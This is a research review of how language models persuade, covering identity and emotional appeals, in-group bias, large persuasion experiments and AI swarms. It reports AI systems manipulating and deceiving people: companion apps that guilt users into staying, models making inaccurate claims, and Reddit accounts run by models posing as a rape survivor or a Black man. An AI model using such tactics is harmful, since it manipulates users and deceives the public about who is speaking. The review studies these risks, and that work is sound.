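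Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled 7,657 of the assistants' turns, choosing up to three techniques for each from a list of 40. It found "logical appeal" in 68.9 per cent of turns and "framing" in 34.3 per cent. Encouragement, the most common technique with an obvious emotional side, appeared in 19.6 per cent.

When the models were instructed to be persuasive, logical appeal rose to 77.4 per cent and framing rose by 18 points, while questions and prompts that encouraged users to reflect fell to 3.7 per cent. The instruction mostly increased the use of techniques the models already used.

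The label closest to an appeal to belonging is "alliance building", which covers attempts to form a partnership or relationship. Poungpeth and colleagues report only that it was 9.4 percentage points more common in the models' turns than in human comments, so it must have appeared in at least 9.4 per cent of the models' turns. It was not among the six most common techniques, so it can't have been more common than encouragement, at 19.6 per cent. If the labels are right, something like an appeal to belonging plausibly appeared in 9 to 20 per cent of the models' turns.

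The topic mattered much more than the user's style. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1 per cent of turns, and alliance building, compliments and affirmation were also more common than in conversations on other topics. If each of the four topics supplied a quarter of the turns, encouragement appeared in about 8 per cent of turns on the other three. Users who vented also received more encouragement and alliance building.

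A warm reply to someone who is struggling is often appropriate and may not push them towards anything. "You're not alone" can comfort a person without giving them a reason to agree or act, and then it isn't an identity appeal as the first section defined it. The labels do not distinguish this kind of comfort from persuasion.

Poungpeth and colleagues also labelled 372 highly rated human comments on the same Reddit posts. Logical appeal appeared in only 22.6 per cent of them. Appeals to negative emotion were 10.3 percentage points more common than in the models' turns, and personal testimony was 7.8 percentage points more common. Threats appeared only in the human comments. The comparison is rough, because the models were holding a conversation while the commenters were replying to a post, and a short comment has less room for several techniques.

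At least one technique appeared in all but three of the models' 7,657 turns, partly because the definition of persuasion was broad. The judge's instructions included an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as an example of logical appeal, and by that standard most competent answers to a "why" question would count. When Poungpeth and colleagues checked the judge against two experts, its precision was only 58 per cent, even though they counted a label as correct if either expert had used it. The large gap between mental health and the other topics is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

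### Advice about changing religion

Few decisions involve group membership as directly as changing religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models about every possible move between 14 religious groups, including atheists and agnostics. Each prompt came from an imagined lifelong member of one group who now felt drawn to another. The models included GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek v4 Pro, so these are the most recent results available.

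Another model, GPT 5.4, scored all 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discouraging the change) to 7 (strongly encouraging it). Six people checked a sample of 28 replies, four at each score, and highlighted the passages that most influenced their own ratings. One researcher then looked for Cialdini's seven principles of influence in those passages. Consistency appeared in 23 of the 28 replies and authority in 17. Unity, the appeal to a shared "we", appeared in none.

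A count of zero in 28 is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a random sample that small could contain no cases when the true rate was as high as about 12 per cent. This sample was also not random, since it contained as many extreme replies as moderate ones, and only one person coded it.

The result also depends on how unity is defined. A chatbot can't plausibly claim to be a fellow Catholic, but it can still appeal to belonging by pointing out what someone stands to gain or lose by joining a group. DeepSeek Chat v3.1 told an atheist drawn to Sikhism that the journey was "a move toward meaning, community, and ethical living". Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses of "an enormous identity and community change". The researcher coded the reply about Sikhism as liking and consistency, and the warning as consistency, social proof and authority. Under the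 definitions used here, DeepSeek's mention of community is an offer of belonging. Claude's warning is at least close to a threat of losing it, though it may also be sound advice.

An average rate could hide differences between models and between religions. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changing religion, while the others tended to encourage it. Nearly all the models supported leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining them. Israelsen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because religions differ in how much they demand of members and how readily they accept new ones. But if a model warns about lost community mainly when users consider certain religions, some users will see many more such appeals than others.

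### When the prompt asks for persuasion

Dönmez and Falenska gave posts from ChangeMyView to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, adding, "You have one chance to change my view." They compared the replies with human comments that had won a delta, which users award to comments that change their view. The models were already old when the researchers ran them in December 2024.

Nearly every model reply expressed "trust", often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective", but few of the winning human comments did. The odds that a text expressed "identity" were about 73 per cent higher for the models. If 15 per cent of the winning human comments expressed identity, for example, about 23 per cent of the models' replies would. The difference was much larger for "support". If 15 per cent of the winning human comments expressed support, about 54 per cent of the models' replies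 would.

The identity figure may include replies that don't appeal to belonging, because the posts were on social and political subjects. A reply about whether atheists face persecution has to mention atheists, and that alone could get it the identity label. Similarly, a reply can get the trust label for a stock opening, regardless of the arguments in the rest of it.

The models were less likely than the successful commenters to express knowledge (odds 47 per cent lower) or similarity (39 per cent lower). The knowledge result seems to contradict the finding that models rely mainly on logic, but Dönmez and Falenska compared the models only with winning comments, which contained more knowledge than other human comments. They also used smaller and older models, and labelled knowledge rather than logical appeals. A reply can reason at length without containing much information, so it could count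 as a logical appeal and still score low on knowledge.

#### Moral words and emotional words

Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, analysed arguments that Anthropic had collected for an experiment on persuasion. People and Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, had written arguments for 56 claims on topics such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. He used a dictionary to count several kinds of moral language, including loyalty, the kind closest to group belonging.

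Claude's arguments had an average moral score of 12.09, about 22 per cent higher than the human arguments' 9.91. The difference came mainly from words about care, harm, fairness, cheating and authority. Loyalty scores were almost the same (1.81 and 1.73). Some words associated with belonging were more common in the human arguments. "Country", for example, appeared 48 times in them and 24 times in Claude's, although the collection contained more of Claude's arguments.

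The dataset probably contains fewer distinct arguments than it lists. It lists 672 by Claude, exactly three times the 224 that 56 claims and four prompts would produce. Every word count in the paper is also a multiple of three, which suggests that the analysis counted each argument once for each of three people who read it. If so, the reported margins of error are too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The overall difference in moral language would still exceed the corrected margins, but some of the differences between individual kinds of moral language would not.

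Carrasco-Farré found no difference in emotional tone either, but his measure could easily miss one. It adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones. An argument that first frightens readers and then gives them hope could therefore score close to zero, the same as a text with no emotional words.

#### Asking for emotional arguments

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, prompted 12 models to change someone's mind on subjects such as abortion, climate change and the death penalty. Some prompts asked for emotional arguments, some asked for rational ones, and some didn't specify a kind. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all of which are now old.

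Prompts for emotional arguments produced more emotional language, as expected. In the most emotional case, about 11 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's words were in the affect category. Replies to the plain prompt had the fewest emotional words overall, although in many models they contained more anger than replies to the emotional prompt. Surprisingly, the emotional prompt also produced more words that the program counts as signs of reasoning. The wording of the prompts may have contributed, because only the emotional and rational versions described the listener's sex and personality.

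Four researchers also read 517 of the emotional and rational replies and marked which of Cialdini's original six principles each one used. A principle counted if at least three of them saw it. Their results appear below next to those from the study of religious advice:

| Principle | Told to persuade (517 replies, old models) | Asked about religion (28 replies, mostly newer models) |
|---|---|---|
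| Social proof | 59% | 32% |
| Authority | 46% | 61% |
| Commitment and consistency | 42% | 82% |
| Liking | 27% | 25% |
| Scarcity | 8% | 0% |
| Reciprocity | 2% | 0% |
| Unity | Not coded | 0% |

The two columns come from different tasks and coders, so the gaps between them mean little. But liking was much more common than scarcity or reciprocity in both. Social proof, consistency and liking all appeared more often when the prompt asked for emotion. Only some uses of social proof are also appeals to belonging. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues did not code unity, so their coding of 517 replies doesn't measure how often the models invoked a shared group.

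#### Asking for messages to a particular group

Models address group identity much more openly when the prompt names an audience. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write short messages supporting either fossil fuels or clean energy for men or women in four age groups. For the 1,320 messages in the main collection, the prompt also named an American region and a theme, such as the economy or patriotism. All three models are from 2024.

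Llama disproportionately used "brother", "bro" and "patriot" in messages to men, and "sister" and "lady" in messages to women. One message from Mistral began "Southwest sisters (25–44), let's lead the charge!" and another addressed "fellow seniors". In these openings, the model writes as a member of the reader's group, which no chatbot did in the sample of religious advice. The claim of membership is false coming from a language model, but a campaign would probably send the message under its own name, and someone in the group might well have approved it.

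Islam's main measure of persuasion combines verbs that give people control, words such as "must" instead of "might", and commands. By this measure, GPT-4o's messages to men scored higher than its messages to women (0.56 against 0.33). The difference was smaller for Llama and not statistically significant for Mistral. The score measures how assertive a message is but not whether it appeals to belonging, so a message addressed to "sisters" could score very low.

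Islam reports which words were unusually common in messages to each audience, but not what share of the messages contained an identity appeal. The prompts also caused some of the pattern directly. Giving a model the theme "patriotism" makes it more likely to write "patriot", but the theme does not explain why the word appeared more often in messages to men.

### Completing "We are" and "They are"

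Models may also favour an in-group without anyone specifying who is in it. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2023), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 models each write about 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". Another program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The models included GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so these results are old too.

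The odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are" than after "They are", while the odds of a negative sentence were 115 per cent higher after "They are". For example, if 30 in every 100 "They are" sentences were positive, about 45 in every 100 "We are" sentences would be. If 20 in every 100 "We are" sentences were negative, about 35 in every 100 "They are" sentences would be.

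People's writing has the same pattern. In the web text that developers use to train models, "We are" sentences had 68 per cent higher odds of being positive than "They are" sentences, which had 69 per cent higher odds of being negative. Most of the models did not differ significantly from this human average. Models further trained to follow instructions, as nearly all commercial chatbots are, generally showed less of both biases.

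To test whether training text causes the bias, Hu and colleagues trained several small models further on tweets by American partisans. This raised the increase in the odds of a positive "We are" sentence from 86 to 361 per cent, and of a negative "They are" sentence from 82 to 550 per cent. One model trained on Republican tweets completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". When the researchers removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the tweets before training, the bias stayed near or below its original level. This is good evidence that models learn the pattern from text and that developers can reduce it by choosing the text more carefully.

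In two large collections of real conversations with chatbots, sentences by both users and models showed substantial warmth towards "we" and hostility towards "they".

A later study, *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), found the same asymmetry in four old models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and two versions of GPT-2. It traced the bias to a small share of the connections in each network. Altering those connections reduced the bias more than altering the same number of random ones, but it also made the models considerably worse at general language tests. Developers therefore probably can't remove the bias by switching off one isolated part.

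These experiments measure favouritism rather than appeals. One model completed "We are" by claiming to be "a group of talented young people". That sentence praises a group but contains no invitation to join it and no request. It also resembles the "About us" page of a company website, where people nearly always describe themselves favourably. Some of the measured warmth may therefore come from promotional writing, and in-group loyalty may explain less of it than the name of the bias suggests.

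### When the relationship is with the chatbot

Companion apps sell a relationship with a chatbot. Users talk to a character that acts as a friend or romantic partner, and the company has a financial reason to keep them talking.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how AI companions respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play users who chatted for a while and then tried to leave, and collected 1,200 farewells from six popular apps. In five of the apps, an average of about 37 per cent of the replies used at least one of six emotional tactics (an early draft gave 43 per cent). Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, or suggested that the companion would suffer if they left. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a photograph, or described the character physically holding them back.

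Rates ranged from about 14 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to improve wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so companion characters don't have to behave this way. The comparison can't show whether the difference came from the underlying models, the companies' instructions to them, or the characters that users choose.

Not all of these tactics appeal to belonging. A companion chatbot's claim that it needs the user appeals to guilt and to the relationship, whereas mentioning a photograph the user hasn't seen mainly appeals to curiosity. In follow-up experiments with American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did, so staying longer is not good evidence that people felt they belonged.

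#### Benchmarks for companionship

Researchers have also built *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of prompts for comparing models. Esben Kran and colleagues (2025) wrote *DarkBench*, a set of 660 prompts, to detect manipulative design in general-purpose chatbots. It covers six problems, including favouring the developer's own products and changing a user's meaning while rewriting a text. The most relevant is "user retention", which they define as trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, particularly in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is.

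Across 14 models from 2024 or earlier, judges found one of the six problems in 48 per cent of conversations on average. Llama 3 70B reached 97 per cent in the user retention category. The 48 per cent figure combines problems that have little in common, most of which do not involve belonging, though it is sometimes quoted as a rate of manipulation.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) focuses on companionship, using 368 prompts that imitate what people have said online about their bonds with chatbots, such as having named one or preferring it to human friends. Judges decide whether each reply reinforces the companionship, maintains a boundary (for example, by reminding the user that the chatbot is a program), or does neither. Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4, all from late 2024 or 2025, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. The models differed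 in which kinds of prompt led them to maintain a boundary.

Both benchmarks use prompts that invite the behaviour they measure, so their rates do not apply to ordinary use. If a user writes "you're my only friend", a model has to respond to the relationship somehow, but few conversations contain such a message. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that about 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, advice or companionship, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent. Those figures come from the company's own analysis of one general-purpose assistant, and nearly every conversation on a companion app might be about companionship or emotional support.

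These counts also cover only what the chatbot writes, so they don't measure whether users are attached to it. Psychologists generally use "attachment" for a bond in which a person turns to someone for comfort, feels safer when that person is available, and is distressed by separation. A user can enjoy an affectionate chatbot every evening without being attached to it in this sense. An appeal such as "please don't leave me" has very little force if the user doesn't think there is a relationship to lose. To find out whether users are attached, researchers have to follow them over time and see what they do when the app is unavailable.

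## Do such appeals make language models more persuasive?

A chatbot might often say "we" without persuading anyone by it. To test whether appeals to belonging and emotion persuade people when a language model writes them, researchers have to vary the appeals deliberately and measure what people think or do afterwards. Several large experiments have come close to this, including four whose first author is Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models).

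### How to test an appeal written by a model

A researcher studying the flood wall vote could invite residents to chat with a model for ten minutes and randomly assign each to one of three prompts. The first tells the model to argue for the repair with facts, the second to appeal to people's sense of belonging to the town, and the third, for the control group, to talk about something unrelated, such as recycling. Residents rate the repair from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researcher compares each persuasion group with the control group.

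She also has to check that the model followed its prompt. A model told to appeal to belonging may quote flood statistics anyway, and one told to stick to facts may open with "as a neighbour". She could have people label a sample of the conversations, or ask residents what they noticed. Without a check, she couldn't tell whether appeals to belonging had no effect or the model hardly made any.

Prompting a model to use a different persuasive style can also change other features of its text. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that the length can change, and that limiting it can make the text less persuasive. Conversations are limited in length too, so a model that uses half its messages to appeal to belonging has less space for facts.

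The large experiments with language models have mostly compared one strategy with another, so they measure what happens when an appeal replaces something else, not when it is added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that facts alone raise support by 10 points, appeals to belonging alone by 6, and the two together by 12. A researcher who compared only the first two would advise the campaign to drop its appeals to belonging, even though adding them to the facts gained 2 points. To measure that gain, she would need separate groups that received facts, appeals to belonging, both, and neither.

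### Facts against stories and values

The largest experiments are those of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 participants in Britain (about 42,000 different people, because some took part more than once), 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random:

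- information: present plenty of facts and evidence
- deep canvassing
- storytelling: share personal experiences and build a narrative
- norms: show that other people agree, especially similar or important people
- moral reframing
- debate: use rhetorical devices from British parliamentary debates
- "mega": use any or none of these strategies
- basic: "be as persuasive as you can"

The information prompt moved attitudes by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next-best strategy beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which have both worked for human campaigners, did significantly worse than the basic prompt. They may still have persuaded people, because an effect well below 8.34 points could still be sizeable.

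None of the eight prompts told the model to offer group membership, threaten exclusion or arouse fear. The norms prompt came closest to an identity appeal, since it told the model to mention people similar to the participant. The experiments are therefore better evidence about stories and values than about the kind of appeal in version B of the leaflet.

The strategies may also suit people better than machines. For example, a model has no childhood or neighbours to tell stories about, and the consent form had warned participants that they might be talking to an AI. The 19 models are also old now, and Hackenburg and his co-authors say their results show that the strategies were less effective as these models used them, not that they are less effective in general.

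Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found a similar pattern in elections. Their models argued for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Likely Trump voters who talked to a model supporting Kamala Harris moved about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points. The models mostly relied on relevant facts and evidence and used few sophisticated psychological techniques. When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became much less persuasive, as Costello and colleagues also found with conspiracy theories. The models made some inaccurate claims, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries.

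Written messages also seem to persuade partly by sounding factual. In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 people on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Messages from a model changed attitudes about as much as messages from ordinary people. The model's messages were more persuasive to readers who thought the author had used facts and a dispassionate voice. But the researchers did not assign those impressions at random, and a reader who already agrees with a message may be more likely to see it as factual.

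People's opinions about how persuasive a message is are a poor substitute for measuring its effect. Participants in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) rated half of a model's messages that used personal stories as persuasive, the highest share for any strategy. But messages that asked about sources were the most likely to precede a change of opinion.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and his co-authors think that the information prompt was the most persuasive because it led models to make many checkable claims. They had GPT-4o count 466,769 of these claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

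Prompts that produced more claims were usually more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect. An earlier preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The interval is wide because the calculation compares only eight prompts, and each prompt's average is itself uncertain.

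The researchers estimated the slope, which measures how quickly persuasion rises with the number of claims, more precisely than the correlation, which measures how closely the prompts follow a straight line. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38), so 15 extra claims would correspond to 4.5 points more.

The researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident, write more or choose better arguments. Any of these could have caused some of the extra persuasion.

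Another part of the study suggests that the number of claims explains only part of a chatbot's persuasiveness. The team trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had the chatbot send the best-scoring of at least 12 possible replies. For two openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation, even though nobody had instructed the second model to prefer facts. At 0.30 points each, the added claims account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could have come from stronger arguments, a warmer tone or even appeals to identity.

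The claims also do not have to be true to persuade. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time with the information prompt and 78 per cent of the time with the other prompts. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of making more claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

### Matching the message to the reader

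An identity appeal has to name a group that the reader cares about, so a model might do better if it knew who the reader was. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and his co-authors gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They also trained some models on data that included details such as age, gender, ideology and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

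The gain is real but small. It is only indirect evidence about identity appeals, because a model that knows someone votes Labour may use that to choose a statistic without mentioning the party. Its small size suggests that different people respond to similar messages. If the best message for a farmer persuaded almost no teachers, knowing the reader's job should have helped a lot.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in two smaller experiments. Their model argued against people's existing views with either a generic message or one customised to their traits and beliefs, and in some versions people could interact with the model. All the versions changed attitudes, but neither customisation nor interaction added much to the effect of a single generic message. Interaction did make a difference in the *Science* experiments, where reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5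 had an effect of 6.9 points and conversations with the same model had an effect 3.60 points larger. Smaller studies could easily miss a difference of that size.

A model can also pretend to belong to the reader's group. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages in the language of American partisans and tested them on 4,955 people. The partisan messages were not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4's ordinary ones, though both rivalled messages by human persuasion experts. Writing like a member of the reader's party apparently did little to persuade them, at least in a single message from an unknown author.

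### Against debaters and canvassers

If stories and shared values are a human strength, skilled people should be able to use them to beat a model that relies on facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) tested this. Participants discussed a British policy in a text chat with either a person or a model, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. The best of them could win £1,000. The researchers told the models to use information.

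| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | The models' lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the model that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. Coaching led them to make about 54 per cent more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

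In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than the results from the randomised prompts. Someone might have turned to stories because the other person had already dismissed the facts. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that these methods gave human persuaders an advantage the models lacked.

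The models' messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37, and lost their entire lead over the coached debaters. Participants also rated the restricted models nearly 12 points lower both for how much they taught and for how strong their arguments were. Ratings for feeling understood fell by about 7 points, so the restriction affected more than the information the models conveyed.

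Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had lied.

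This complicates the idea that facts persuade better than appeals to identity. A model that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes makes one about every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways the claims might persuade. Each claim could add a little weight to the case, or making more claims could raise the chance that one of them matters to the person. People could also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, the claims would then act as a cue, much as a likable speaker or a shared group can.

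In that case, the effect should fade relatively fast. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 rated the policies a second time. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The intervals are too wide to tell which effect faded faster, so the follow-up doesn't establish how the claims worked.

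### When the aim is action

A campaign may care more about whether people vote, sign or donate than about what they think of a policy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same strategies change opinions and prompt action. Models discussed real petitions with 14,779 British adults, on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and voting reform. The study counted people as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate page and pressed the button.

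In the first of two experiments, the information prompt raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts. But it raised signing by about the same amount as the others (12 against 13 percentage points). The second experiment, in March 2026, used newer models and compared eight strategies. Two of them bear directly on appeals to identity and emotion:

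- *Emotional activation* meant arousing empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and stories of injustice.
- *Identity labelling* meant encouraging participants to see themselves as people who act on their values.

The other six were making a specific plan to act, building from small commitments to larger ones, imagining the regret of doing nothing, giving facts about the issue, giving facts about what one person's action achieves, and choosing freely among all of these.

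To check that the models had followed their prompts, the researchers asked participants how strongly they had felt each strategy's intended effect. Participants generally gave their highest ratings to the effect their own model had targeted. For example, those whose model had the emotional prompt reported that it aroused emotion.

All eight strategies increased signing. The free choice worked best (23.7 points), followed by planning (21.2) and commitments (20.6). Facts about the issue came last, at 16.2, so emotional activation and identity labelling each fell between 16.2 and 20.6 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on the difference between any two is roughly 4 points, so the experiment is too imprecise to rank the middle strategies. It does show that emotional and identity appeals can go with large increases in signing, and that facts about the issue no longer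 come first when the aim is action.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by the difference between persuading and mobilising. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. For example, a resident who wants the flood wall repaired but wasn't going to vote doesn't need more figures from the engineers. She might respond to a reminder that she is someone who turns up when it matters, or to help planning when to go to the polling station.

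A simpler explanation may also account for the small differences between strategies: all eight prompts told the model to get the participant to sign, while the control group's model never mentioned the petition. A direct request from a polite conversational partner may account for much of the effect, whatever else the model said. Signing a petition during a paid survey also takes far less effort than most political acts.

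Identity labelling is not quite an appeal to belonging either. "You're someone who acts on your values" describes an individual and invokes only a vague group of people who do the same. The idea comes partly from a 2011 study by Christopher Bryan and colleagues, in which asking Americans about "being a voter" raised turnout more than asking about "voting". A larger field experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues (2016) found no such effect. A model-written message to supporters such as "everyone on your street has signed" would test belonging better, but the petition experiments did not include one.

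#### A pound for charity

The last experiment comparing models with human experts measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The model increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a control group, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

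Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to share facts about what a donation achieves. Participants still rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms from the petition study, including emotional activation and identity labelling. The model's largest leads were for helping people plan (15 points) and building commitment (about 13). It led by about 10 points on information about impact, the only one of the seven mechanisms it had been told to use.

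The ratings record people's impressions of their partner, so they can't show whether the model raised money through emotion and identity without being told to. Someone who has just decided to give may remember the whole conversation as more moving, which would help explain why the model did better than the canvassers on all 14 questions. Researchers would have to label the conversations to find out whether the model used more identity appeals than the canvassers, and vary those appeals at random to find out whether they raised money.

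In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, attempts to induce guilt were associated with fewer donations. This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since persuaders may try guilt as a last resort after being refused.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants in the donation study a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation, whether with the model or a canvasser.

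### Invented identities on Reddit

Participants in all these experiments knew they were in a study. In a more realistic test, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum between November 2024 and March 2025. Language models wrote more than 1,700 comments for these accounts, and the forum's users did not know that they were talking to machines or taking part in research.

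Some of the accounts claimed identities that supported their arguments. One posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, another as a male survivor of statutory rape, and another as a trauma counsellor. In some cases, a second model had also guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators told users about it in April 2025 and complained to the university that it had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and the company banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

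The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, to keep out harmful ones, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. They argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the test. One of the prompts had falsely told the model that users had given informed consent. Critics answered that other researchers had studied machine persuasion with volunteers, and that people who discuss sexual violence or racism on a forum have a strong interest in knowing whether a self-described survivor who replies to them is a real person.

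The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish its results.

A draft had already circulated by then, and it reported that the accounts changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. Personalised comments succeeded about 18 per cent of the time and generic ones about 17 per cent, which fits the small effect of personalisation in the *Science* experiments. Comments from a model trained to write like the forum's most successful users succeeded least often, at about 9 per cent. The draft never went through peer review, and other researchers haven't been able to examine the analysis properly.

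Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the false identities made the comments more persuasive, because the researchers did not randomly assign which comments would claim one. "As a Black man" is also mainly a claim about the speaker's experience and authority, and it appeals to shared identity only when the reader is a Black man too.

### Long contact, hidden authors and crowds of false members

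Most of the conversations in these experiments lasted less than 15 minutes. People who use a chatbot every day for a year may come to treat it as a friend, and a friend's disapproval can matter more than a stranger's. In the closest available study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. They measured loneliness and emotional dependence, but not whether the chatbot could change anyone's political views. Nobody has yet randomised the appeals a companion chatbot makes over several months and measured the effect on its users' beliefs.

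Hiding AI authorship may matter more for appeals to belonging than for arguments. Hackenburg and his colleagues note in the study of human experts that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, but those tests mostly involved policy arguments. A statistic about floods is true or false whoever reports it, whereas "I live behind the wall too" depends entirely on who is speaking, so a reader who learns that a machine wrote it loses the reason to be persuaded by it. This is an inference, which researchers could test by comparing the same appeal, from a speaker who claims to be a neighbour, with and without an AI label.

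The most worrying version of this involves many false speakers at once. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues argue that language models allow one operator to run a "swarm" of coordinated accounts. Each account could keep the same personality and remember earlier conversations. The accounts could join a community, learn how its members talk, and adjust their posts to what works. Because the accounts would seem independent, real members could mistake their agreement for the group's opinion. Several of the paper's co-authors, including David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, also ran the experiments that found facts so effective.

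The argument can hold even if no single message is persuasive. Suppose the town's online forum has 200 members, and 80 of them support repairing the wall. Someone adds 100 false accounts that all support it and mostly talk about football. Support now appears to have risen from 40 per cent to 60 per cent (180 out of 300), before any real resident has changed her mind. Residents who want to agree with their neighbours have a new reason to support the repair, and opponents may stop posting because they think they are outnumbered. An experiment that tested any one of the false posts might find no effect.

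Some evidence supports the individual steps. Chaiken's work suggests that people use others' reactions as a rule of thumb, and the Michigan letters showed that pressure from real neighbours can raise turnout. Tianqi Song and colleagues (2024) had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, keeping the content the same. Those who talked with several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' opinion. The study was small and the conversations were short, but the design separates the effect of the number of agents from the effect of what they say.

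There are also reasons for doubt. The Internet Research Agency's posts had no detectable effect on the Twitter users who saw them, and the operators that AI companies have caught using language models mostly struggled to get attention. In the *Science* experiments, telling people that others like them agree was not the most persuasive strategy. A swarm also has to get past the platform's checks and avoid suspicion from long-standing members. People who learn that forums are full of fake accounts may stop trusting apparent majorities, including real ones.

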